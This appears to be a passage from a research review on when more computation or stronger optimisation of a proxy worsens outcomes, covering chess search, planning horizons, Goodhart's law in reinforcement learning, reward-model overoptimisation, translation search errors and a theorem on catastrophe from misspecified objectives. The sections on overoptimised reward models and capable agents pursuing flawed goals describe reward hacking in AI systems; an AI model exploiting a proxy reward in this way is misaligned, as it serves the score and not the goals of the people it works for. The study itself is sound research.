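Berliner also describes the opposite mistake, in which a program takes a small gain within its horizon and gives up a larger one beyond it. In his example, White can advance a pawn immediately and win a knight for it, but must then try to checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. If White had made two bishop moves first, it could have forced the pawn through to become a queen. Berliner blames this mistake on a lack of chess knowledge, since a player who knows that the pawn can be promoted later has no reason to hurry. But that knowledge follows from the rules, and a program with enough computation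 could work it out.

### Models that leave out known facts

Planners who know how a system works may still use a simpler model because they cannot run the full one. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that every intelligent system, human or machine, has to simplify because even moderately complex systems have too many possible states to represent. He infers from a theorem by Conant and Ashby that control is always imperfect when the system is more complex than the model of it, and concludes that failures from optimising a simplified model are inevitable.

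Manheim's example is the poker game Texas Hold'em, in which each player receives two private cards and all players share five more. With two players, there are 1,326 possible hands for the first, 1,225 for the second and 1,712,304 possible sets of shared cards. Multiplying these gives about 2.8 trillion deals. He cites an estimate that betting raises the number of possibilities to around 10^18, even with a limit of three rounds of betting at each stage.

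Poker players cannot see each other's cards, but they know exactly what is in the deck and how likely each deal is. The harder task is to work out what an opponent's bets imply about the hidden cards, while allowing for bluffs and for what the opponent infers from the player's own bets. Early researchers made poker manageable by studying versions with a single bet size and no raising. A strategy that is optimal in such a version may be poor in a game where opponents can raise.

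Manheim shows that simplified models will be imperfect, but not how much harm they will do. That depends on whether the omitted facts matter for the action chosen using the model. Suppose that a manager can choose any combination of 100 projects. Each is worth 10 on its own, but any two chosen together interfere, which reduces their combined value by 1 on average. The manager knows the reduction for all 4,950 pairs. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, too many to check one by one, so the manager ignores the interference and adds up the projects' separate values.

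The simplified model works well for small combinations. It predicts a value of 20 for two projects, which are worth 19 on average. But according to the model, the best choice is all 100 projects, with a value of 1,000. Their true value is 1,000 − 4,950 = −3,950, while ten projects picked at random would be worth 55 on average. The farmer who extended a straight line beyond the tested doses made a similar error, but the manager already has all the data and would learn nothing by measuring the interference again.

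### Stopping early

The manager could avoid this disaster by adding one project at a time and stopping when no further project helps. The result would then depend on which improvements are possible in single steps. If a bridge and its access road each lose money alone but are profitable together, the manager would never select them.

Berliner found the same weakness in chess programs. In one endgame, White's king had to go around by the edge of the board to attack Black's pawns. Programs of the time gave credit for a central king, so they would move it to the most central square available. On the next move they would have to move it away, and would choose the square that lost the least credit. They would therefore miss the winning route, which began with moves that scored worse.

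Satisficing, Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option, has a related effect. It replaces a full ranking with a proxy with only two values, good enough and not good enough. When several options are good enough, the choice depends on the order of search. Suppose a shop has 20 products worth 1 to 20 to a customer, who takes the first one worth at least 12. If the products are in random order, the customer gets 16 on average. If the shopkeeper puts the product worth 12 at the front, the customer always takes it and gets 8 less than the best product would give, even if the customer can judge every product perfectly.

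Experiments suggest that people search like this. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, asked people to choose between amounts of money written as strings of additions and subtractions. All the information was in front of them, but finding the largest amount took mental arithmetic. Most worked through the options one by one and stopped at one that was good enough. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure. People were good at picking the best of the options they had looked at, but they looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices.

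### Opponents who can calculate more

A chess player who knows how far ahead a computer searches can exploit that limit, just as a shopkeeper can exploit how customers search. In 1983, Friedel did this to draw a lost position against a commercial chess computer. He could have captured a trapped knight immediately, but he moved his king away instead. To delay the knight's capture, the computer gave up two pawns that it needed to win.

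*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows how a seller of securities could exploit even the most sophisticated banks in a similar way. Its first example is a deliberately artificial contract that contains a 1,000-digit number and makes a payment that depends on one of that number's factors. The seller knows the factors because the seller multiplied them to produce the number. The buyer can read the whole contract but has no practical way to find the factors. For a smaller example, it is much easier to multiply 7,019 by 5,683 and get 39,888,977 than to recover the two factors from 39,888,977.

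The paper's main model is closer to the mortgage securities involved in the 2008 financial crisis. A seller has loans in many classes, each containing similar loans. In an ordinary class, each loan has a 50 percent chance of default. In a "lemon" class, every loan defaults. Buyers know these probabilities and roughly how many lemon classes to expect, but only the seller knows which classes they are. The seller combines the loans into many products. Each product contains loans from different classes and pays a fixed amount unless too many of them default. The contracts are public, so every buyer can see which loans are in which product.

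If the seller assigns loans to products at random, the lemons are spread thinly and rarely cause a product to fail. This is why standard economic theory holds that pooling protects buyers from a seller's private information. But the seller can also pack extra lemons into some products, which Arora and colleagues call planting a "booby trap". Suppose that up to 100 of 1,000 classes are lemons, and that a product contains 100 loans and pays nothing if more than 65 default. The product fails about 0.4 percent of the time if it contains 5 lemons, and about 45 percent of the time if it contains 30. A buyer who assumes random assignment will pay far too much for the product with 30 lemons.

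A buyer with unlimited computation could detect the tampering without knowing which classes are lemons. The buyer would check every possible set of 100 classes to see whether some group of products draws on that set unusually often. Random assignment almost never produces such a pattern, so finding one would reveal the tampering. With 1,000 classes, however, there are about 6 × 10^139 sets to check.

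Even if brute-force search is slow, a faster algorithm might exist, so the argument needs an assumption about computational complexity. The products and classes can be drawn as a network, with a line from each product to every class it draws on. A trap is a cluster of products and classes with more lines between them than chance would produce. The "densest subgraph assumption" states that, for certain sizes of network and cluster, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random network from one with a planted cluster noticeably better than by guessing. (A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) Nobody has proved this assumption. Arora and colleagues consider it consistent with current knowledge, but they chose a version close to the strongest possible and accept that better algorithms would weaken their results.

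The possible damage depends on the type of product. With the all-or-nothing products described above, an undetectable trap can cost buyers more than the lemons would have cost them without pooling. In the more common type, extra defaults reduce the payment gradually, and the lemons always cost buyers less than they would without pooling. Still, if random pooling reduces that cost to 1 percent of its original level, a hidden trap can raise it to roughly 10 percent.

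Arora and colleagues don't claim to show that sellers did this before the crisis, and they think historical data may not be able to settle the question. Their buyers also don't know which assets are lemons, so limited computation isn't their only problem. But two buyers with the same information would fare differently if only one could complete the check.

### Does a known goal need a proxy?

Manheim and Garrabrant assume that their regulator uses a proxy because its knowledge is incomplete. If people use proxies for the same reason, then someone who knows the goal should not need one, and every proxy failure should ultimately be due to ignorance.

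Knowing how a goal is defined is different from knowing how well each action serves it. A manager choosing among projects may know exactly how to calculate the value of any combination, but be unable to do it for all of them. A chess player knows what counts as a win, but usually cannot tell which move leads to one. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing an action requires computation, which takes time, so perfectly rational agents can exist only in trivial environments. Manheim and Garrabrant also allow for "simple lack of foresight" as a cause of failure.

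The chess player needs more computation, and no new observation of the world can replace it. This remains true even if we define knowing the goal to include knowing the value of every position, so that the player counts as not knowing the goal.

If a program finds the move with the best material count and that move loses the game, the loss still counts as knowledge error under the shortfall formula, as it did in Simon's simplified factory problem.

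A proxy can even work better than the true goal for an agent with limited computation. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis study programs that learn to maximise a numerical reward. They argue that a designer can sometimes get more of the reward the designer cares about by giving a limited program a different one. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) treat choosing this different reward as an optimisation problem.

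Suppose a robot can plan only two steps ahead and the prize is six steps away. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching the prize, every plan it can consider is worth zero, so it has no reason to prefer any direction. If the designer also gives it a small reward for each step closer, it walks straight to the prize. But if a wall blocks the way and the route around it starts with three steps back, the same reward keeps the robot at the wall. A robot that could plan the whole route would not need the extra reward and would not get stuck.

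## When does more computation make the outcome worse?

More computation makes the outcome worse when it leads the optimiser to an action that ranks higher on the proxy but lower on the true goal. In the school with five timetables, this happened because test scores were a poor measure of learning. A planner with the right goal can also do worse by looking too far ahead with a model built from little data.

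### Planning further ahead than the data allow

Suppose a robot can go through a left door or a right door. Either door may lead to a good room, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to a bad room, which gives no reward. Going left also gives an immediate reward of 2. Each door leads to the good room half the time, so going left is better by 2 on average. The robot doesn't know these probabilities, but it has tried each door five times.

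If the robot multiplies a reward t steps away by 0.99^t, the good room is worth 99. One extra success in five tries then adds about 20 to a door's estimated value, which outweighs the payment of 2. So the robot goes right whenever the right door has the better record, which happens by luck 38 percent of the time. If it multiplies by 0.5^t instead, the good room is worth only 1, and the robot always goes left, which is the correct choice.

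Short-sightedness can also lead to a worse outcome. If the right door really led to the good room 90 percent of the time, the robot would lose about 38 by going left. The short-sighted robot would make this mistake every time, while the far-sighted one would avoid it 88 percent of the time.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyse this trade-off in Markov decision processes. In these processes, an agent moves between states, and its action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies an action for every state. The discount factor γ is the number that shrinks later rewards, 0.99 or 0.5 for the robot. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for 0.99 and 2 for 0.5.

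Jiang and colleagues separate two discount factors that people usually treat as one. The evaluation factor, γ_eval, is a fixed part of the true goal. The planner may choose the planning factor, γ, up to γ_eval. The agent estimates a model from data, finds the best policy in that model at γ, and follows it. The planning loss is how much worse this policy does than the best possible one, measured in the true model with γ_eval, at the starting state where the gap is largest.

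Their Theorem 2 limits this loss. Suppose that there are S states and A actions, that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and that it has seen n outcomes of every action in every state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R · [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] · √( ln(2·S·A·N(γ)/δ) / 2n )

The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second term is the loss from relying on an estimated model, which rises with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data.

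N(γ) is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ for some set of transition probabilities, given the known rewards. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so without ties only one policy can be optimal, and errors in the transition probabilities cannot change the choice. As γ rises, the set of possible optimal policies can grow but never loses a member. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues take a problem in which some policy is optimal at a low γ and add a chance that the agent stays where it is at each step. This slows everything down, so the same policy is optimal at a higher γ. For example, a policy optimal at γ = 0.5 is also optimal at γ = 0.9 if the agent stays put with an extra probability of 8/9.

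If γ is close enough to 1 and the highest reward is not available in every state, there are at least A^(S−2) candidate policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A larger set gives the planner more chances to find a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it is related to the optimiser's curse.

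### How loose is the bound?

The bound is far too loose to use for choosing a horizon. With 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, no policy can lose more than 100. If the agent has observed each action 25 times in each state, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, where it equals 99.7. Even if N(γ) stayed at 1, the agent would need more than 200 observations of each action in each state before the bound was lowest at a horizon of two steps. The bound's U-shape also doesn't prove that the loss is U-shaped, since an upper bound can rise while the loss falls.

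The experiments by Jiang and colleagues are better evidence. They generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each problem, they created 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random actions. They then solved each estimated model exactly at eleven values of γ. In the typical problem they plot, the loss fell and then rose as γ increased, and stayed at about 5 or less. With more data, the loss was lower and its lowest point moved to a higher γ. Averaged over all the problems, the best γ was between about 0.4 and 0.65, which gives a horizon of only two or three steps, although the goal extends over about a hundred. In almost every problem, the best γ tended to rise with the amount of data.

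The planner can test different horizons on data it has set aside. Jiang and colleagues divided the data into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and evaluated the policy in a model built from the third. Over 10,000 random problems, this method came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. They warn that the check is biased when the third part is small, because a model built from few observations makes the world look less random than it is.

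The planner in these experiments solved every problem exactly, so a lower γ changed what it was maximising. The results are a case of harmful computation if we take the proxy to be the estimated value at γ_eval and treat a short horizon as a way to maximise it only partially, using less computation. The computation error is then negative whenever the short-horizon policy does better.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a planner whose model was accurate but too large to solve. It used UCT, an algorithm that builds a search tree by simulating possible futures from the current state. On RockSample, a standard test problem, they gave it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision and varied how many steps ahead each one ran. An intermediate depth always scored best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. Longer simulations require more computation, so using extra computation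 only to increase depth eventually lowered the score, even though the planner had complete knowledge of the rules.

### Experience from other tasks, and poor visibility

Knowledge from related tasks can replace some of the missing data. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that faces a series of related tasks and combines its estimate for the current task with the average of its estimates from earlier tasks. Suppose that no transition probability differs from its average across tasks by more than 0.1, and that the agent has already seen many tasks. The paper's rule gives the earlier average about 95 percent of the weight if the agent has 5 observations of each action in each state, and about 17 percent if it has 500. In a small simulation in which the agent knew the true average, giving that average more weight lowered the loss and lengthened the best planning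 horizon.

In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) criticise earlier bounds, including the one from Jiang and colleagues, for ignoring the structure of the problem. Every finite problem has a discount factor, the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy no longer changes. Planning with a higher discount factor and an estimated model adds error without any benefit. If actions don't affect the next state, the agent needs to consider only the immediate reward. Lefebvre and Durand's own bound depends on how strongly actions affect the next state and how much the states differ in value. It is tighter when the model is accurate enough, but calculating it requires the true model.

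They argue that shorter horizons are especially useful when the agent cannot see the whole state. They took 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merged the states into fewer and fewer groups, so that the agent could not distinguish states in the same group. As the number of groups fell, the Blackwell discount factor also tended to fall. With only one group, all states looked the same to the agent, so the best it could do was choose the action with the highest average reward. But their agents reacted only to the latest observation. An agent with a memory might need a longer horizon, because it could spend several steps gathering information.

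Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the longest horizon worked best. With moderate noise in the sensors, some shorter horizons did better than the longest, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task at any horizon.

### Searching deeper in a game

A game program with perfect knowledge of the rules can also play worse when it looks further ahead. The computer scientist Dana Nau described this effect, now called lookahead pathology, around 1980.

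Suppose that every position offers two moves, and that 61.8 percent of positions are wins for the player about to move, independently of one another. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, which has probability 0.618² = 0.382, so the share of wins stays the same at every depth. The program searches to a fixed depth, judges whether each final position is won or lost, and works backwards. Each judgement has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. In the starting position, one move wins and the other loses, and the program picks at random if they look equally good.

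| Moves ahead | Chance of choosing the losing move, positions independent | Chance of choosing the losing move, alternatives alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 25% | under 0.01% |

When the positions are independent, errors become more common as the program passes its evaluations back up the tree. It scores a lost position as won if it misjudges either of the two positions that follow, so the chance of error nearly doubles. Many won positions have only one winning move, and the program scores such a position as lost if it misjudges that move alone.

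The last column shows the case where, below the first choice, the two moves from any position always lead to the same result. A won position then has two winning moves, and the program must misjudge both to miss the win. Errors now cancel faster than they accumulate, so deeper search helps.

Deeper search also helps if the program evaluates later positions more accurately. With independent positions and a small error rate, that rate would have to fall by about 19 percent with each extra move to offset the growth in errors. A search that reaches the end of the game makes no errors, because the rules determine the result. Real games often meet these conditions at least partly. Neighbouring chess positions are usually similar, and some lines end quickly in checkmate, which helps explain why chess programs generally play better when they search deeper.

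### Pursuing the wrong reward

The planners and game programs discussed so far had the right goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that knows how the world works but has the wrong reward function. The paper explains geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls as the agent optimises the wrong reward harder.

For any policy, one can count how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The frequencies that the agent can achieve form a solid shape with flat faces, and the proxy and the true goal are two directions in the surrounding space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also makes progress towards the goal. But eventually the agent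 reaches a face of the shape and has to continue along it, in a direction that still raises the proxy and may lower the true goal.

Suppose a small clinic has ten hours, and each consultation takes two hours and each follow-up call takes one. The clinic uses the number of consultations as its proxy, but consultations and calls have the same true value of 1 each. It starts with one consultation and four calls, worth 5 in total. The first two extra consultations use spare time and raise the true value to 7. After that, each new consultation replaces two calls, and the true value falls back to 5 at five consultations and no calls. If a consultation were worth three calls, the true value would rise from 7 to 13 and then to 15, so every extra consultation would help.

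In this two-dimensional picture, following the boundary reduces a goal if the goal's direction is further from the proxy's than the line at right angles to the boundary is. That line is about 27 degrees from the proxy's direction. The goal that values both services equally is 45 degrees away, so following the boundary reduces it. The goal that favours consultations is 18 degrees away, so following the boundary increases it.

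Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop. If someone can guarantee that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most θ, the agent should continue only while

(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved) ≥ sin θ · (length of the proxy's direction vector)

In the clinic, each unit of movement along the boundary adds 0.45 to the proxy. The clinic stops at the boundary when θ = 45 degrees, because the threshold is then 0.71, but continues when θ = 18 degrees, because the threshold is only 0.32. Under steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so once the gain falls below the threshold, it stays below it.

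"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tested how often pursuing a proxy more strictly eventually lowers the true reward, using mazes, cliffs, random problems and decision trees. Each proxy was a blend of two random reward functions, one of which was the true goal. The agent acted partly at random, and it followed the proxy more strictly as the "optimisation pressure" increased. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, though the rate may differ for proxies that people design rather than generate at random. The drops were smaller when the agent had a shorter horizon, but they depended little on the number of states. Optimisation pressure is only a stand-in for computation, since following a proxy less strictly doesn't necessarily take less calculation.

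The stopping rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it often stopped too soon because it has to protect against every goal within the angle θ, including many for which going further would have been better. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10 percent in the random problems to about 44 percent on the cliffs. In the random problems, the median loss was only about 0.1 percent. The rule can also miss the best action. The clinic that values both services equally stops at 7, although ten calls and no consultations would be worth 10. If the true angle is larger than θ, the agent may do as much damage as it would without the rule.

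### Extremely capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that fully understands its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. They ask how much information about the true goal the proxy must contain to prevent a catastrophe.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the goal. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over. An agent with an uninformed reward function understands the environment but pursues an arbitrary goal. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that the first outcome is much better than the second, and call a result catastrophic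 if its value is below a threshold v between the two.

Let b be the average true value that results from the best uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, they also take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. Let p be the highest of these chances. Their Theorem 1 states that an agent can reach the threshold only if its proxy contains at least this many bits of information about the true goal:

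(1/p) · [ v · log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)) ]

The term in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the proxy must also cover what to do when a safe outcome turns out to be impossible. With v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the term in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

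This is a lot of information to collect from human judgements, but much less than Marklund and colleagues' illustration implies. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and then multiply this by millions or billions of outcomes. A complete description of one outcome may well be that long, but picking out a safe outcome takes much less information unless safe outcomes are extremely rare. For the bracket to reach a terabyte, b would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

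The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that the factor 1/p may stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. But if a group has 1,000 outcomes, each independently achievable with a chance of one in a million, the chance that at least one is achievable is about one in a thousand, and grouping reduces the required information by a factor of 1,000.

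The theorem also assumes that the true goal is unrelated to what is achievable. People often value things they already know how to get, such as food and working electricity, so a proxy that favours familiar outcomes may need less information than the theorem requires.

The safety of uninformed behaviour also depends on the setting. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent for an electricity grid, where random changes would rarely pass review. Random steering in a fast-moving car, however, would be immediately dangerous. Their theorem applies when arbitrary behaviour is fairly safe and causing serious harm takes skill.

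They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information about the goal is available, some combination of a proxy and a limit on the agent's capability produces a better result than an uninformed policy. The limit is a penalty for moving away from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. For example, with two such policies whose proxy values are 1 and 0, a moderate penalty might lead the agent to choose the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time instead of always.

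The result holds only if some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a designer's own proxy will work, and the improvement may be tiny. The penalty also doesn't limit computation, since an agent may need a lot of it to find the right mixture. The theorem therefore supports restraint in pursuing a proxy, but it doesn't show that a slower computer would provide that restraint.

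### When more search is safe

John Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart* argues that harm needs a special explanation. If the proxy is the true goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, further optimisation still improves the result on average under a wide range of assumptions. This is why the employer who chose among more applicants got a better hire, even though the shortfall grew.

When options arrive at random and independently, more search never lowers the average result if options with higher proxy values have, on average, equal or higher true values. Examining another option never lowers the highest proxy value found, so the expected true value never falls. Independent noise satisfies this condition if its probability curve is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the curve never bends upwards. Normal and exponential noise are log-concave, but noise with a power-law tail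 is not.

More search can make the outcome worse even when the errors have a light tail. Suppose that half of all products are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and that each product's score equals its value, except that one score in 100 has a typing error that adds 10. The errors are independent of value, and their tail is light because they never exceed 10. A buyer who takes the highest-scoring of 10 products gets a good one 95 percent of the time. With 138 products this falls to 75 percent, because the winner is often a worthless product with a typing error. With 1,000 products it rises to 99 percent, because at least one good product almost certainly has a typing error too, and it outscores every worthless product.

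The robot with two doors compared the same two options however far ahead it looked, but its estimate became much noisier as the horizon grew. The left door's real advantage stayed at 2, so the long horizon gave the robot a worse proxy.

Search is also safe if every available action affects the true goal only through the proxy, and a higher proxy value always means a better result. Wentworth's example is a factory that measures its success by the number of nails it makes. In his simplified model, the number of machines affects only the number of nails, so the factory can safely use this measure to decide how many machines to run. The measure is a poor guide to choosing a mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails but makes each one less useful.

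Even then, a random starting point might leave room for improvement. If the factory were making giant, useless nails, a smaller mould would improve both their number and their size. Wentworth thinks that real organisations have usually made such easy improvements already, so they can raise one measure only by sacrificing another, like the clinic once its spare time has run out. The sacrifice may still be worthwhile at first. A perfectionist factory may be making too few nails, so a push for quantity would help until the nails became too small.

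## What happens in experiments when search is strengthened and the objective is kept?

To isolate the effect of computation, an experimenter has to change the search and keep the proxy fixed. This is easy in machine translation, because the program that scores translations is separate from the procedure that searches for a high-scoring one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, compared the usual fast searches with an exact search, which always finds the highest-scoring translation. The exact search produced by far the worst translations.

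### Exact search in machine translation

A neural translation model is a network trained on sentences paired with their translations. It uses the source sentence and the words translated so far to assign a probability to every possible next word, including a marker that ends the translation. Multiplying the probabilities of a translation's words and end marker gives the probability of the whole translation, which serves as the proxy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word fragments, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can score them all.

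Greedy search takes the most probable next word at every step. Beam search keeps several partial translations at once. With a beam of ten, the program extends each partial translation by every possible word, keeps the ten most probable results, and repeats this until the most probable one is complete. It misses the best translation if the beginning of that translation drops out of the top ten.

The exact search works because each added word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. The search starts with the probability of the translation that beam search found. It then follows the other possibilities word by word and abandons each one as soon as it is less probable than the best complete translation so far, since no continuation of it could be the most probable translation.

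Stahlberg and Byrne tested the three searches on 2,169 English news sentences, using the same German translation model throughout. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. A "search error" is a sentence for which the search missed the model's most probable translation.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations | Length relative to human translation |
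|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% | 1.02 |
| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% | 0.06 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. To see how this can happen, suppose the model gives the end marker a probability of only 0.001 at the start, and each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7. The good translation then has a probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, which is lower than the empty translation's 0.001.

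Greedy search never finds this empty translation, because at the first step it chooses the option with probability 0.7 over the one with 0.001. A beam of ten also drops it if ten first words are more probable. A much wider beam may keep it. Its probability then stays at 0.001 while the other translations grow longer and less probable, until it is the most probable one left. In the experiment, widening the beam beyond ten also lowered BLEU by making translations too short, although a beam of 100 still made search errors on 53.6 percent of sentences.

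Translation researchers use "search error" for computation error and "model error" for knowledge error. They count the affected sentences, whereas the shortfall formula measures the value lost. If BLEU stands for the true goal, the computation error with a beam of ten is 2.1 − 30.3 = −28.2 points. BLEU is only a proxy for quality, but any sensible measure would rate a reasonable translation above an empty one. Going from greedy search to a beam of ten raised BLEU by a point, so extra search helped at first, before it did harm.

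Stahlberg and Byrne found the same fault in several networks. The most probable translation was empty for 47.7 percent of sentences with an older recurrent network and 41.2 percent with a convolutional one. The share was lower, at 25.8 percent, with a larger and better version of their main model. Long sentences were affected most. With the main model, the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 words and word fragments.

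### Holding the length fixed

Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring each translation to be more than a quarter as long as the original sentence. Many of the most probable translations were then only 30 to 50 percent as long as the original. The model was biased towards short translations in general, of which the empty translation was the extreme case.

They then fixed the length of each translation completely. This made exact search much slower, so they tested only the 48.3 percent of sentences on which it could finish. When exact search had to match the length of the beam-search translation, both scored 37.0 BLEU, so finding the most probable translation of a given length neither helped nor harmed. When it had to match the length of the human translation, its score rose to 37.9. That gain came from extra information, since a translation system doesn't normally have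 a human translation to copy the length from.

Practitioners commonly divide the logarithm of a translation's probability by its number of words, so that long translations are no longer at a disadvantage.

| Search (same 48.3% of sentences) | BLEU, original score | BLEU, score divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of ten | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam of 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

With the original score, switching from a beam of ten to exact search lowered the result by almost ten points, but the switch made practically no difference when the score was divided by length. The best result still came from the original score and a beam of ten, so Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that dividing by length does not repair the underlying fault in the model. It does make the result much less sensitive to the amount of search, which is useful if faster computers make more search possible.

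### A task where exact search is harmless

Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, repeated the comparison on a simpler language task, using data from 90 languages. A neural network receives a word and a grammatical description and must produce the right form, such as the German genitive plural *Brüder* from *Bruder*. The networks work much like translation networks, but they choose letters instead of words.

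A Transformer, the same type of network as in the main translation experiment, reached 90.34 percent accuracy with greedy search and 90.37 percent with exact search. Greedy search already found the most probable answer more than 99 percent of the time, so a stronger search could change few answers. The empty string was never the most probable answer.

The other network was a neural version of a hidden Markov model, an older statistical design. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 86.03 percent with greedy search to 85.60 percent with exact search. In languages with at least 10,000 training examples, accuracy rose from 93.60 to 93.72 percent, so the losses came from languages with less data. The empty string was the most probable answer 8.65 percent of the time in languages with fewer than 1,000 examples, and almost never in those with at least 10,000. For Zarma, a West African language with 56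 training examples, it was the most probable answer 81 percent of the time.

Forster and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between inflection and translation but test neither. One is that translation may need far more training data than inflection, perhaps more than anyone could collect. The Zarma result fits this explanation. If the explanation is correct, the harm from exact search comes from missing knowledge.

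The other explanation is that a word usually has one correct form, whereas a sentence has many good translations. Suppose that 1,000 equally good translations split 90 percent of the probability evenly, and the empty translation has 0.1 percent. Each good translation then has only 0.09 percent and is less probable than the empty one, even though together they are 900 times as probable. On this account, the model's probabilities may be quite reasonable, and more training data would not correct the mistake, which is to use the probability of a single translation as the proxy for its quality.

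### Picking the best of many answers

Search is also easy to vary in language models. In best-of-n selection, a model generates n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Increasing n strengthens the search without changing the reward model.

The standard early experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings of so many answers would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the true goal and trained smaller ones on its judgements to act as proxies. As they selected harder on a proxy, the true score tended to rise and then fall, and larger proxies held up better. For best-of-n selection, they fitted the gain in true score with the formula

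gain = d · (α − β · d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally produce, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks when n, the number of answers generated, is about 150, and returns to zero when n is about 24 million. Because d grows very slowly with n, best-of-n selection is a mild form of optimisation, and a user may never generate enough answers to notice the decline.

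### Search guided by a verifier

Later systems apply the scoring program while the answer is still being written. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied this on two mathematics problem sets, GSM8K (school level) and the harder MATH. The search resembles beam search in translation, but works with solution steps instead of words. The language model proposes several next steps, a second model called a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the search continues from only the highest-scoring ones. Yu and colleagues tested two kinds of verifier, one that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer and one that judges whether each step is correct.

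They compared this search with repeated sampling, which generates the same number of complete solutions without guidance. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. When each method produced one solution, guided search with the step-checking verifier led by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, guided search with the other verifier lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

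The gap at 32 solutions was widest on the hardest problems, where guidance should be most valuable. The table shows guided search's lead in percentage points for one of the two language models and the verifier that estimates the chance of success.

| MATH problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
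| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

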